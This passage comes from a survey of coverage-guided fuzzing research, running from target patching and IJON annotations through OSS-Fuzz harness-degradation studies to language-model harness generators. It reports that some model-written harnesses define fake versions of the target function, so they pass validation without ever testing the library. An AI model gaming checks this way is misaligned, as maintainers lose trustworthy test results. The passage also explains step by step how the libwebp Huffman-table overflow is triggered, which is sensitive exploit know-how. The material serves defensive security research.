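The danger is that a patched program can crash in ways that the real one can't. Consider this fragment of a file parser:

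```c
#ifndef FUZZING
    if (crc32(body, len) != stored_crc) return ERR_CHECKSUM;
#endif
    if (len > sizeof(buf)) return ERR_SIZE;
    memcpy(buf, body, len);
```

If the program is built with `FUZZING` defined, the compiler leaves out the checksum test. Crashes in the code after the test still reveal real flaws, because an attacker can calculate the right checksum for any file. Once its checksum is corrected, the saved input will also crash the original program.

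Removing the size check as well would cause an overflow on every long input. The sanitizer's report would look just as serious, but the real program would reject those inputs. Digital signatures are a harder case because bypassing the signature check lets the fuzzer test the code behind it, but an attacker without the key may be unable to reach that code, as with the session tickets in Mbed TLS. Replacing a random number with a constant can also mislead if the real generator never produces that constant.

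Some fuzzers patch the target automatically. Sarafov and colleagues mention T-Fuzz, which flips branches the fuzzer can't pass and can therefore report false positives. In their own tests, they counted a success only if the saved input also worked on the unmodified program. It makes sense to do the same check after manual patching, once someone has restored the input's checksum. A custom mutator that repairs the checksum avoids the problem because it leaves the target unchanged.

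### Annotating the program's state

Other blockers persist because edge coverage doesn't measure partial progress. For example, suppose a program reads letters as moves through a maze and crashes at the exit. A few short inputs can execute the code for all four directions and for hitting a wall. After that, an input that gets close to the exit executes the same edges as one that goes back and forth near the start. AFL also counts roughly how many times each edge is executed, which favors longer walks but doesn't show whether they lead toward the exit.

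IJON, which Aschermann and co-authors introduced in *Ijon* (2020), lets an analyst add the missing information to the target's source code. In this example, one line is enough:

```c
void walk(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    int x = START_X, y = START_Y;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < size; i++) {
        int nx = x, ny = y;
        switch (data[i]) {
            case 'a': ny--; break;
            case 'b': ny++; break;
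            case 'c': nx--; break;
            case 'd': nx++; break;
            default: return;
        }
        if (maze[ny][nx] == WALL) return;
        x = nx;
        y = ny;
        IJON_SET(ijon_hashint(x, y));   /* the annotation */
        if (maze[y][x] == EXIT) abort();
    }
}
```

`ijon_hashint` combines the two coordinates into one number, and `IJON_SET` enters that number in the fuzzer's coverage map. Reaching a square for the first time now counts as new coverage, so the fuzzer keeps the input and can extend it later. AFL++ has since adopted IJON. Docs.rs' *afl 0.18.1*, the documentation for using the fuzzer with Rust, includes a test with a maze of 31 by 31 squares. The solution takes roughly 150 moves. There are about 10⁹⁰ sequences of that length, but the maze has only 961 squares, so the fuzzer needs to keep at most a few hundred intermediate inputs.

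RUB-SysSec's code repository, *IJON SPACE EXPLORER*, lists annotations for other situations. `IJON_MAX` favours inputs that increase a value, such as a player's horizontal position in Super Mario Bros., where levels run from left to right. `IJON_DIST` favours inputs that bring two values closer together. *Ijon* reports that a fuzzer with such annotations could complete levels of Super Mario Bros. and get past hash-table lookups, which scramble the input before using it. The annotated fuzzer also found new security flaws in real software and solved programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest for automatic hacking systems.

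Annotations can also add too many inputs to the corpus that count as progress only by the annotated measure. RUB-SysSec therefore recommends running the annotated fuzzer alongside ordinary ones, which pick up any input that gets past the obstacle and ignore the intermediate inputs.

### Value coverage

Annotations can help the fuzzer find the web-server bug from GitHub's article. The server divides by `FRAME_SIZE * 2 - r.padding`, and `FRAME_SIZE` is 2,156, so a request whose padding field equals 4,312 causes a division by zero. GitHub proposes using value coverage, which rewards the fuzzer for trying new values of a variable even if they take the same path through the code.

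Recording each of the 4.3 billion possible values separately would overwhelm the fuzzer, so the article suggests grouping them into buckets. Small values could have narrow buckets, with a single one for everything else:

```c
uint32_t bucket = r.padding < 65536 ? r.padding / 1024 : 64;
IJON_SET(bucket);
```

This creates 65 buckets. The value 4,312 falls in bucket 4, which covers 4,096 to 5,119. Once the fuzzer has an input in that bucket, it only needs to try other values nearby. A random value from the bucket has a 1 in 1,024 chance of triggering the bug, compared with 1 in 4.3 billion for a random 32-bit number.

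An analyst could go further and use `IJON_DIST(r.padding, FRAME_SIZE * 2)` to steer the divisor towards zero. But anyone who writes that line has already noticed that the divisor could be zero, so the fuzzer would only confirm the bug. With buckets, the analyst only needs to suspect that the padding matters.

Clang and libFuzzer can track the values used in divisions without annotations, but users can switch this on only for whole files or functions, not for individual variables. Tracking comparisons doesn't help, since the bug involves a division. GitHub's article recommends value coverage for variables that an attacker controls directly and that take part in critical operations, but adds that choosing these variables is difficult and depends mostly on experience.

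Running the same code in a different order can also produce a different state without covering new edges, for example when a program's plugins all modify the same global variables. AFL++ can record which functions led to an edge, or the last few locations before it, so that an edge reached in a new context counts as new coverage.

### Choosing the variables automatically

In *SandPuppy*, Paliath, Trickel and colleagues tried to automate the choice of variables to annotate. SandPuppy fuzzes the target for a while and records every value that each integer variable takes. It discards apparent constants and booleans, since edge coverage usually captures what a boolean does. Among the rest, it looks for counters, variables that take a fixed set of values (such as message types) and related variables (such as a pair of coordinates). It adds suitable annotations, fuzzes several annotated versions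 in parallel and repeats the process with the new inputs.

To recognise a counter, for example, SandPuppy divides a variable's history into stretches of rising or falling values. It then calculates

h = |rising stretches − falling stretches| / all stretches.

A variable that only counts up or only counts down scores 1. A coordinate in the maze that rises in five stretches and falls in four scores 1/9, so it probably isn't a counter. Other tests check whether the variable's highest value grows with input size and whether it differs from run to run. SandPuppy ignores a loop that always counts to ten because it provides no information about the program's state.

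SandPuppy solved mazes and levels of Super Mario Bros. without human annotations. On real programs, it generally achieved better coverage than AFL, AFL++ and four other tools. It also found at least ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in PcapPlusPlus, a library for network traffic, and one in dmg2img, a converter for disk images. The method replaces an analyst's understanding of the code with statistics about the code's behaviour, so in each round it can consider only variables that some earlier input has exercised, and it handles only integers.

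### Asking people for inputs

People can also help a stalled fuzzer without reading any code. In *Rise of the HaCRS*, Shoshitaishvili, Weissbacher and colleagues (2017) tested this by modifying Mechanical Phish, their entry in the Cyber Grand Challenge. Mechanical Phish combined AFL with symbolic execution, which calculates inputs that would take a different branch. The modified system, HaCRS, also sent small tasks to people and added the inputs they produced to the fuzzer's corpus.

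Each participant saw a short description of a program, examples of earlier sessions, and a terminal for using the program. HaCRS also displayed messages that the program contained but had not yet printed, and suggested words that the program might accept. The participant's score depended on how much new code the input reached. The researchers recruited 183 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and spent about $1,100 on their work. These recruits didn't need to know anything about computing. The researchers also recruited five computing professionals as "semi-experts".

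The test set was 85 programs from the contest, each with at least one known flaw. Every configuration ran for eight hours. One of the researchers had classified the programs by semantic complexity, or roughly whether a person could reason about what the program was for, so a chess game would count as complex but a compression tool would not.

| Configuration | Programs crashed, of 85 | Of these, semantically complex | Median code coverage |
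|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts only | 0 | 0 | 47.19% |
| Non-experts and semi-experts | 1 | 1 | 47.19% |
| Fuzzing | 28 | 26 | 42.87% |
| Fuzzing and symbolic execution | 36 | 31 | 44.91% |
| Fuzzing and people | 48 | 45 | 52.38% |
| Fuzzing, symbolic execution and people | 56 | 51 | 53.45% |

People alone reached more code than the fuzzer but crashed almost nothing. The benefit came from combining the two. For example, one noughts-and-crosses game crashes if the player finishes a round and then types "START OVER". Neither AFL nor symbolic execution won a round. The participants won quickly but typed "PLAY AGAIN", as prompted. The fuzzer then replaced this with "START OVER", and the game crashed.

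Symbolic execution works poorly on such programs because it changes one branch at a time. Winning a game requires a series of sensible moves, and a person can plan these from the rules. In a pizza-ordering program, where customers choose the crust first, then the cheese and then the toppings, people reached 52% of the code, while the automatic methods reached 19%. For programs without this kind of meaning, adding people to fuzzing and symbolic execution produced no additional crashes.

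The experiment favoured people in two ways. The researchers chose only programs with a text interface that people could use, 85 of the 250 available. The fuzzer also started from a single seed, the word "fuzz", although the contest's organisers had supplied good test cases for each program. The participants were in effect writing a seed corpus while the fuzzer ran. Their inputs were much better than that single seed, but the experiment didn't compare them with a well-chosen corpus.

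The semi-experts made almost no difference to median coverage, but the study was poorly suited to measuring the value of expertise. They worked on only 23 of the 85 programs and wrote 115 of the more than 21,000 test cases in all the experiments. The median over all 85 programs would hardly have changed even if they had done very well on theirs. They were also unfamiliar with program analysis and security, so no security experts took part.

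The interface may also have held the semi-experts back, and Shoshitaishvili and colleagues suggest an "interface issue" as a possible explanation in their presentation of the results. They had designed it for people without technical knowledge and left out information that an expert could use, such as a diagram of the program's branches. Emails they received suggest that technically minded participants became frustrated and gave up sooner. The semi-experts did cause the only crash that people produced without a fuzzer, by creating a variable with a blank name in a small calculator program.

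Non-experts differed from one another far more than the two groups differed from each other. The most productive non-expert completed 67 tasks on 48 programs and contributed to 28 crashes, eight of which the automatic methods had missed. The average participant completed 4.5 tasks and contributed to 0.3 crashes. Some of the gap in crashes reflects the number of tasks completed, but the top participant also contributed to about six times as many crashes per task.

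## How much skill the work takes, and what happens when attention lapses

The non-experts who helped HaCRS could start straight away because the researchers had already prepared the programs and connected them to a fuzzer. Developers fuzzing their own projects have to do this setup themselves, and many beginners don't get past it.

### Getting a fuzzer to run

Plöger, Meier and Smith (2021), in *A Qualitative Usability Evaluation of the Clang Static Analyzer and libFuzzer*, gave both tools to 32 master's students in computer science and six people who competed in Capture the Flag hacking contests. The Clang Static Analyzer examines source code without running it. Most participants got it working without significant problems, but they had severe difficulties getting libFuzzer to run at all. libFuzzer takes much more preparation. A static analyser can work from the project's ordinary build,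 but libFuzzer also needs a harness and a specially compiled target.

The same researchers then compared libFuzzer with AFL in *A Usability Evaluation of AFL and libFuzzer with CS Students* (Plöger, Meier and Smith, 2023). Forty-seven students worked for up to 20 hours each, and only 17 (36%) finished all the tasks. Even those 17 found some steps complex and confusing. AFL did better than libFuzzer overall. One likely reason is that AFL can fuzz an existing program that reads a file, so a beginner may not have to write a harness first.

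These results don't show whether the students lacked knowledge of the fuzzer or of the code they were fuzzing. If the code were the main difficulty, people should do better with programs they wrote themselves. Plöger's doctoral dissertation, *On the Usability of Coverage-Based Fuzzing of C/C++ Programs* (2024), found no evidence of a practical difference between fuzzing one's own code and someone else's. This doesn't rule out a modest advantage, but it fits with the trouble people had starting libFuzzer and suggests that beginners mainly lack knowledge of the tool.

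Working developers also struggle with the tools. Nourry, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023), in *The Human Side of Fuzzing*, read 829 discussions from the issue trackers of OSS-Fuzz and the projects it tests. Two of the researchers labelled each discussion independently, and 266 described a difficulty with fuzzing. They sorted these problems into 39 types, 22 about fuzzing itself and 17 about using an outside service, in this case OSS-Fuzz. One type is faults in build tools or external dependencies that crash the fuzzer or make the build fail. Fixing these takes patience with compilers and packages but little understanding of what the target does.

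Nourry and colleagues also sent a survey to 1,545 people involved in fuzzing and received 106 complete answers. Most respondents were experienced programmers but fairly new to fuzzing:

| Experience | Under 3 years | 3–5 years | 6–10 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional software development | 13 | 15 | 27 | 51 |
| Fuzzing | 47 | 40 | 13 | 6 |

Getting started is probably harder than it appears from either sample, because people who quit on the first afternoon are unlikely to open an issue on the OSS-Fuzz tracker or appear on a list of fuzzing practitioners.

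Knowledge of the target matters more once the fuzzer is running, as it did in the long diagnosis of the blockers in libpng and igraph. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* proposes that less experienced people do the preliminary work for automated analysis, and that experts take over the programs on which the analysis fails.

### How harnesses age

Görz, Schilling and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation*, used eight years of OSS-Fuzz records, from October 2016 to October 2024, to study whether this work is needed only once or the harness needs constant care as the software around it changes. After removing projects with too little data, they had 342 projects in C and C++, about 454,000 coverage measurements and 49,000 bug reports. They counted each update to a project's harnesses as the start of a new harness version, for a total of 9,609 versions. In a preprint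 of the study with the same title, Görz, Schilling and colleagues (2025) had filtered the same records less strictly and kept 433 projects and 29,019 versions.

The researchers expected updates to raise coverage, so they compared the best coverage in the seven days before each update with the best in the seven days after. In the preprint, the mean increase was only 0.26% and the median was zero. Coverage changed by less than 5% after 92.36% of the updates, rose by at least 5% after 5.54%, and fell by at least 5% after 2.1%. The researchers also found almost no immediate effect in the 2026 version, which used stricter filtering.

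This may be partly because many of these updates were not meant to extend coverage. The researchers identified updates automatically, mostly by looking for changes to C and C++ files with "fuzz" in their path, so even an edit to a comment could count as an update.

OSS-Fuzz's coverage percentage can also hide an improvement. It is the number of lines that ran divided by the number of lines in the compiled fuzzing programs, and the compiler leaves out code that no harness can reach. Suppose a project's harnesses execute 6,000 of 10,000 such lines, or 60%. A developer then adds a harness for a 5,000-line module, and the fuzzer executes 2,000 of those lines. Coverage drops to 8,000 of 15,000 lines, or 53%, although the fuzzer now tests a third more code. This can't be the whole explanation, because Görz and colleagues got similar results when they used the number of covered lines instead of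 the percentage.

Harness updates had a clearer effect on the number of bugs found. OSS-Fuzz found a burst of bugs in the first days after an update, most visibly when coverage had risen by at least 5%. Some of these bugs were older than the update, so the previous harness had missed them. Others were new, since developers often change the harness and the rest of the project at the same time. The burst remained when the researchers accounted for this by dividing the number of bugs by the number of changed lines.

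Over the longer term, projects that updated their harnesses more often per changed line also found more bugs per changed line, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This correlation may be inflated because both rates are divided by the number of changed lines. A project that changes little code therefore tends to score high on both, even if its harness updates achieve nothing. The correlation between update rate and coverage, which doesn't have this problem, was weaker, at 0.37.

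The preprint also reports that OSS-Fuzz found one bug for every 14,474 changed lines in projects with less than 35% coverage and one for every 3,985 in projects with more, which is 3.6 times the rate. Projects above 50% had about the same rate as those just above 35%. The comparison doesn't prove that raising a project's coverage would have the same effect, because projects with good coverage may differ in other ways, such as the kind of code they contain.

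### The case for leaving harnesses alone

Görz and colleagues found that mean and median coverage hardly changed for more than a year after a harness's last update, though they had expected it to decay. The decline was statistically significant but small. After half a year, only about 5% of harness versions had lost 5% coverage or more. Some improved, either because developers added code that the harness could already reach or because they fixed a bug that had been blocking the fuzzer. The rate of bugs per changed line also stayed stable after the initial burst.

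This is good evidence that fuzzing doesn't need constant attention. A harness calls a library through its public functions, which rarely change in mature libraries. Developers keep editing the code behind those functions, including code the harness already reaches, so the fuzzer has new bugs to find. The preprint cites an earlier analysis by Zhu and Böhme in which about 77% of newly discovered bugs were regressions, meaning bugs introduced by a recent change.

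However, the result applies only to harnesses that still build, because Görz and colleagues excluded those that had stopped working altogether instead of counting their coverage as zero. In the 342 projects, 18% of the daily coverage reports were missing, mostly because of broken builds. OSS-Fuzz also favours established projects with many users, and the researchers suspect that younger, faster-changing software would fare worse.

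The coverage measure can also miss new code. If developers add a module that no harness calls, the compiler may leave it out of the fuzzing programs, and then neither the percentage nor the number of covered lines will fall. A stable figure therefore means only that the fuzzer still tests the code it used to test.

To find out why coverage sometimes does collapse, two of the researchers examined 322 cases, most of them drops of 5% or more that lasted at least a month:

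| Main cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Very small or suddenly shrunken corpus, often because the measurement broke off early | 158 |
| Report began to include code from other projects | 47 |
| New features or stricter checks in the project | 33 |
| Some of the harnesses stopped building | 27 |
| Compiler began to include code it had previously left out | 23 |
| Mistakes in updating a harness | 12 |
| Other or unclear | 22 |

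Many of these drops didn't reflect worse fuzzing. In the most extreme case, two external libraries with a combined 42,000 lines entered the coverage report of a project with 255 lines of code. The project's coverage fell by 93%, though the fuzzer may have tested those 255 lines as well as before. In the largest group of drops, the coverage measurement often ran out of memory or time, and OSS-Fuzz still recorded it as successful. The researchers have since worked with the OSS-Fuzz team to correct this.

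The real failures were easy to overlook because fuzzing continued. At the end of 2022, OpenSSL stopped compiling in the fuzzing build of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl lost several harnesses, but others still built, so OSS-Fuzz had no complete failure to report. Fuzzing of curl was ineffective for about a year before anyone repaired the build in early 2024. In Little-CMS, a colour-management library, developers simplified a harness and permanently reduced its coverage. In open62541, a library for industrial communication, a change made the program stop early whenever it received a certain type of message. Many inputs in the corpus contained such a message before the interesting part, so they became much less useful.

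Coverage can also stay high when fuzzing has stopped achieving anything. Görz and colleagues describe a project whose seeds alone reach 80% of the code but whose integrity check rejects every mutated input, so the daily report would show 80% indefinitely. They therefore added corpus size to Fuzz Introspector's reports, along with a warning when an existing harness disappears. In the data, most harnesses need no attention for long periods and a few fail abruptly, so alerts like these suit them better than regular maintenance does.

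### Gaps that were there from the start

Stable coverage isn't reassuring if it was low to begin with, and Görz and colleagues found that only around a third of projects exceeded 50%. GStreamer, the multimedia framework of the GNOME desktop, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when the researcher who wrote GitHub's article found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. Ubuntu uses GStreamer to generate thumbnails, so opening a folder can be enough to make it process a malicious file. The project had two active fuzzers and about 19% coverage. By comparison, OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers, and the compression library bzip2 had 93% coverage.

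This happened because most of GStreamer had never had a harness, not because an existing one had degraded. The researcher also blames a false sense of security. Many developers aren't security specialists, and once a project is in OSS-Fuzz, they may feel that Google is protecting it and stop thinking about it.

Poppler, which Ubuntu's document viewer Evince uses to display PDFs, had much better figures, with 16 fuzzers and about 60% coverage. Even so, a colleague of the researcher published an attack on Evince that took over a computer when its user opened a malicious file. The flaw was in DjVuLibre, a library for DjVu, an older format for scanned documents. Evince shipped with DjVuLibre by default, but the OSS-Fuzz build didn't include it, so improving Poppler's own harnesses could not have exposed the flaw. The build did include other Poppler dependencies, such as FreeType and libpng, but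 their low coverage suggests that the fuzzer could run their code but received no feedback on which inputs had reached new code there.

The third case is Exiv2, a library that reads and writes image metadata. GitHub's security team helped to enrol it in OSS-Fuzz, which found several vulnerabilities. More than three years later, outside researchers were still reporting new ones. The article attributes this to a habit of concentrating on decoders, which process files from strangers. Encoders get less attention, although a website that converts uploaded pictures runs both.

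These cases are consistent with the data on longevity, because Görz and colleagues measured whether coverage changed over time, while the GitHub researcher looked for code that fuzzing had missed all along. He selected the three projects because serious bugs had survived in them, so they can't show how common such gaps are. They do show that a project can stay enrolled for years without anyone asking which parts of the software an attacker can reach and whether a harness covers them. The researcher aims for more than 90% coverage, including encoders, before he turns to finer measures such as value coverage.

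### The WebP flaw

OSS-Fuzz missed CVE-2023-4863, a buffer overflow in libwebp, Google's library for WebP images, even though its reports showed that the fuzzers had extensively covered the code for lossless images, where the flaw was. Google fixed the flaw in Chrome in September 2023 and warned that attackers were already exploiting it. Ben Hawkes, who analysed it in Isosceles' *The WebP 0day*, thinks attackers probably also used it to install the Pegasus spyware on the iPhone of someone working for a civil-society organisation in Washington.

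Lossless WebP images use Huffman coding, which gives short bit patterns to common values and long ones to rare values. Four values could have the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111, with lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. No code is the beginning of another, so a decoder can tell where each one ends. A code is complete if every sequence of bits leads to some value, with no gaps. For codes of this kind with lengths l₁, l₂, and so on, that is the case exactly when

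Σ 2^(−lᵢ) = 1.

The example satisfies this, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

A WebP file stores only the lengths, in compressed form, and libwebp builds lookup tables from them. The first level of each table has 256 entries, one for every possible combination of the next eight bits. Codes can be up to 15 bits long, and those longer than eight need second-level tables, so the total size depends on how the long codes are distributed. libwebp builds five tables one after another in a single block of memory. It sets the size of the block in advance by adding up the largest tables that complete codes can produce. For the image in the published demonstration, that is

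654 + 630 + 630 + 630 + 410 = 2,954 entries.

These maximum sizes are correct. Hawkes enumerated all the valid codes for the smallest table, and none needed more than 410 entries. But libwebp checked whether a code was valid only after writing its table. An attack therefore has two parts:

1. The first four codes are complete, and each produces a table of the maximum size. Together they fill 2,544 entries and leave exactly 410.
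2. The fifth code is invalid and produces a table that is too large. libwebp writes past the end of the block before it reaches the check that would reject the code.

In the demonstration, the fifth code has 40 values. Five of them have codewords of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 bits, and the other 35 have codewords of 9 to 15 bits. The lengths add up to 32,726/32,768 in the formula above, just short of 1, so the code is incomplete. Its table needs 414 entries, four more than there is room for. If the earlier tables are slightly smaller than the maximum, this table fits and libwebp rejects the file without harm. Hawkes found other invalid codes that write as far as 400 bytes past the end.

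Coverage feedback barely helps the fuzzer here. An input that produces a table with 630 entries can take the same branches as one that produces 620, so the fuzzer won't keep it just for coming closer to the maximum. The problem resembles the toy program that compares all four letters of "MAZE" at once, except that the target is much longer and no comparison contains the answer. An annotation that rewarded larger tables might supply the missing feedback, but whoever wrote it would already have to suspect the flaw, as with the annotation that steers the web server's divisor towards zero.

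### Would a better setup have found it?

SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities*, by the lead developer of AFL++, originally reported that a well-configured fuzzer could find the flaw. He corrected the article because the seeds had accidentally included a partly corrupted image.

His setup was much more favourable than that of an ordinary fuzzing campaign. He fuzzed the library's own command-line decoder, which he knew could trigger the bug. He used the known crashing file to identify the functions that led to the flaw, and restricted coverage feedback to those. He then ran more than a dozen copies of AFL++ with different settings, including some that track comparisons and some that record the context of each edge. None found a crash in three days when started from five ordinary images. They found one only when he supplied a seed that already had two thirds of the special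 tables, and even then it took about 40 hours.

He estimates that the fuzzer would have to guess about 20 bytes without feedback. If only one combination worked, that would mean searching 256²⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, possibilities. Many different inputs trigger the overflow, so the odds are better, but three days without a crash suggest they are still very poor.

Two of libwebp's seven OSS-Fuzz harnesses crash as soon as they receive the malicious file, so the harnesses weren't at fault. Mozilla's Firefox browser also uses libwebp. In Mozilla's bug report for the flaw, *Out-of-bounds write in BuildHuffmanTable*, one developer asked why fuzzing had missed it. Another replied that the existing fuzzer detected the problem when given the file but had never produced such a file itself. He left open whether the corpus was inadequate or the bug was hard to find "by design".

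The evidence from SRLabs partly supports both explanations. A better corpus would have helped, but only if it contained a file extremely close to the attack, which ordinary images are not. Hawkes also acknowledged that a fuzzer might succeed if it happened to start from such a file. The two analysts differ mainly on symbolic execution. Hawkes doubted that standard fuzzing could find the flaw but thought newer symbolic methods might, whereas the AFL++ developer says they can't either.

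The AFL++ developer has other criticisms of OSS-Fuzz. It runs each fuzzer for only a few hours at a time, which leaves little fuzzing time if the target is slow or the corpus is large. It also merges results using libFuzzer's coarser measure of coverage, and he says each merge loses 10–20% of the coverage that AFL++ finds. Better settings could therefore expose other bugs, though they would not have exposed this one.

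Google responded to the flaw by writing a new fuzzer specifically for libwebp's Huffman code. Hawkes ran it briefly on the vulnerable version, and it didn't find the bug. He suspects that the original discoverer found the bug by reading the code, noticing that libwebp wrote the tables without checking whether they fitted, and persisting until they found that the reason for omitting the check was wrong. Hawkes needed about three full working days to produce a crashing file, even though Google's patch showed him where to look and he had help from another researcher, who had written a program for creating images with arbitrary code lengths.

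He contrasts the case with an earlier flaw in FreeType, another overflow that attackers exploited in a heavily fuzzed library. In FreeType's case, though, the harnesses no longer matched how real programs used the library, and he believes fuzzing would have found the bug if someone had updated them. GitHub's article adds examples where a new harness would help little, such as a flaw in the XML library libxml2 that needs an input of more than two gigabytes. Another, in Poppler, occurs only after a counter has gone through all its 4.3 billion values, which took 12 hours in a demonstration, whereas fuzzers usually stop a run after less than a second.

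## Language models as authors of harnesses, seeds and grammars

Other projects in OSS-Fuzz besides GStreamer have lacked harnesses. In August 2023, Google reported that OSS-Fuzz covered only about 30% of an average project's code. Adding harnesses would help the most, but writing them was one of the few steps that still needed a person, and many maintainers are volunteers. Google therefore tried using a large language model to write them.

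### OSS-Fuzz-Gen and the usual pipeline

The resulting system, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, and most later generators follow roughly the same steps:

1. **Choose the code.** A tool such as Fuzz Introspector identifies functions that the existing fuzzers hardly reach.
2. **Gather context.** The system collects the function's declaration, the types and header files it needs, and examples of code that calls it.
3. **Draft.** The model receives this material and writes a harness.
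4. **Compile.** The system builds the harness together with the project.
5. **Repair.** If the build fails, the model gets the error messages and revises the harness. This repeats until the build works or the attempts run out.
6. **Run.** A trial of 30 to 60 seconds checks that the harness calls the function, increases coverage and doesn't crash at once.
7. **Judge crashes.** After a longer run, the system decides whether each crash comes from the library or from the harness.

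Google's first version drafted harnesses and repaired build errors. The early drafts didn't compile, but after several rounds of work on the prompts, projects gained between 1.5 and 31 percentage points of coverage. The largest gain was in tinyxml2, a small XML parser whose line coverage rose from 38% to 69%. Google estimated that a person would have needed at least a day to do the same.

By January 2024, when Google published the system's code, the generated harnesses were reaching new code in 160 projects, though the system couldn't produce a working harness for many others. In November 2024, Google reported that the harnesses had covered more than 370,000 additional lines across 272 C and C++ projects. They had also exposed 26 vulnerabilities in projects that already had hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. One was a flaw in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades, and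 Google believes the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it.

Another new bug was in a function of cJSON, a JSON library, that already had a human-written harness. A second harness with different options can therefore be worthwhile even where coverage looks complete.

### Why drafts fail

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, examined where the pipeline breaks down. They used 85 functions from 29 C projects in OSS-Fuzz and gave each model three attempts per function. The table shows for how many functions each model produced a working harness, depending on what the prompt contained:

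| Model | Task and declaration only | With headers and the function's source code | With headers and examples of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 55 | 64 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 49 | 54 | 67 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 49 | 60 | 61 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42 | 53 | 57 |

Example calls to a function helped every model more than the function's source code did, although for Qwen the difference was only one function. Calling code shows which objects to create before the call and in what order. FUDGE and FuzzGen used the same information years earlier.

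Without it, models invent what they need. One harness for BIND 9, a DNS server, had to prepare a buffer object. BIND has a function for this, `isc_buffer_init`, but the prompt didn't include it, so the model made up a function called `create_buffer_mock`. It also called two outdated cleanup functions. The compiler rejected the result, and the repair step searched the project for the functions in the error messages. It found nothing useful, because `create_buffer_mock` had never existed and the cleanup functions were obsolete.

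A harness that defines its own fake version of the function under test is harder to catch. It compiles, runs and increases coverage, but it never tests the library. The researchers' check for such fakes parses the harness and rejects it if it defines a function with the target's name. When they switched this check off, 61 of DeepSeek's harnesses passed validation with the minimal prompt, and 24 of those contained fakes. With examples of calls in the prompt, 23 of 70 contained fakes. For Claude, six of 56 harnesses contained fakes with the minimal prompt, and none did with the examples.

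The researchers added this check to their generator, HarnessAgent, along with tools for searching the code and a procedure for telling harness faults from build set-up faults. On 243 functions, each from a different project, HarnessAgent succeeded within three attempts for about 87% of the C functions and 81% of the C++ functions, compared with 69% and 64% for the best earlier tool.

The standard for success here is modest, since one harness in eight never reached its target function in an hour of fuzzing. The researchers also generated 1,854 harnesses for 11 libraries. These led to reports of 15 real bugs and 43 false positives.

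### Crashes that aren't bugs

OSS-Fuzz-Gen is especially prone to false positives because it often targets functions deep inside a project that existing harnesses rarely reach. *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LibRaw, a library for camera images. The internal function `crxDecodePlane` receives a pointer to an image object that other code has already prepared. The harness passes it random bytes instead. The function treats these bytes as an image object, follows whatever addresses they contain, and crashes. This crash can't happen in normal use if every real caller passes a proper object.

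The researchers ran OSS-Fuzz-Gen on 1,555 functions and tried two remedies. First, an agent (a model that can use tools and act on the results) read each function and wrote down its requirements, such as a minimum buffer size or a setup call, before another agent drafted the harness. The share of harnesses that met all the stated requirements rose from 39% to 63%. Crashes fell by only about 5%, from 5,080 to 4,835, and the system still classified 70% of those as false. In a sample of 20 remaining crashes, 12 had occurred in functions the first agent had not analysed.

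The second remedy applied to crashes that OSS-Fuzz-Gen had attributed to the program. Another agent examined the function's callers to determine whether real input could produce the crash, and rejected 57% to 65% of these crashes. In one case, a function of the FlexBuffers data format read the last two bytes of a buffer without checking that it had two. The agent rejected the crash because the project's own command-line tool checks the length first. The rejection is right for that tool, but another program that skipped the check would still crash.

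A rejection rate doesn't show how many of the rejections were correct. When the researchers reviewed 20 of the agent's analyses, they considered only ten reliable. They also ran the agent three times on each of 200 crashes, and it reached the same conclusion every time for 68%. Nearly all of these consistent conclusions were rejections, and an agent that rejected everything would be perfectly consistent. Some of the disagreements came from different assumptions about how people use the software. For example, one crash required a user-controlled value to be zero, which the agent considered possible in one run but assumed no user would do in another.

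Generating and refining a harness in this way cost less than a dollar in model usage, but the time a maintainer spends checking its crashes can be worth far more.

### Grouping functions by their data

Other generators try to avoid false crashes by choosing better combinations of functions. *Thinking More, Harnessing Better* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents SynapseFlow, which groups functions by the data structures they pass to one another. In j40, a library for JPEG XL images, one function turns a block of bytes into an image object, another takes a frame from that image, a third extracts the frame's pixels, and a fourth reads a row of them. SynapseFlow follows this chain and puts all these functions and the cleanup call into one harness. For the same library, OSS-Fuzz-Gen produced a harness that called only two functions.

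SynapseFlow then writes the harness in stages and checks each one. If a stage fails, it returns to an earlier version that worked instead of patching the faulty code.

On 17 libraries and eight applications, SynapseFlow covered on average 3.07 times as many branches as OSS-Fuzz-Gen and 4.26 times as many as PromeFuzz, another language-model generator. The second figure is high largely because PromeFuzz wasn't designed for applications. On the libraries alone, SynapseFlow covered 1.60 times as many branches as PromeFuzz. SynapseFlow did poorly on programs that require a valid encrypted exchange. In the SSH server Dropbear, it covered 118 of 8,012 branches, still more than the other tools did.

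The evaluation counts 31 of SynapseFlow's 40 distinct crashes as genuine bugs, a precision of 77.5%. However, seven of the 31 were in deprecated functions, and 17 were in functions whose documentation makes the caller responsible for supplying valid arguments. A maintainer could reasonably call many of those 17 misuse. The remaining seven were ordinary bugs, and the projects have confirmed five of them.

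### Automating the whole campaign

All these systems need a person to prepare the project first. In *FuzzAgent*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had four doctoral students set up earlier generators for new libraries, which took 5 to 12 hours per library. Their own system starts from the source code alone. Separate agents build the library, find seeds and a dictionary, write harnesses, study coverage and investigate crashes.

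It completed this process for 20 libraries in each of five rounds without human help, at an average cost of $3.17 per library. It did much better than Sherpa, an agent in the study of generation failures, which also managed the whole process itself but solved only nine of the 85 functions, partly because it sometimes reused the project's existing fuzzer instead of creating a new one. FuzzAgent gives its agents specialised tools for building, fuzzing, measuring coverage and debugging.

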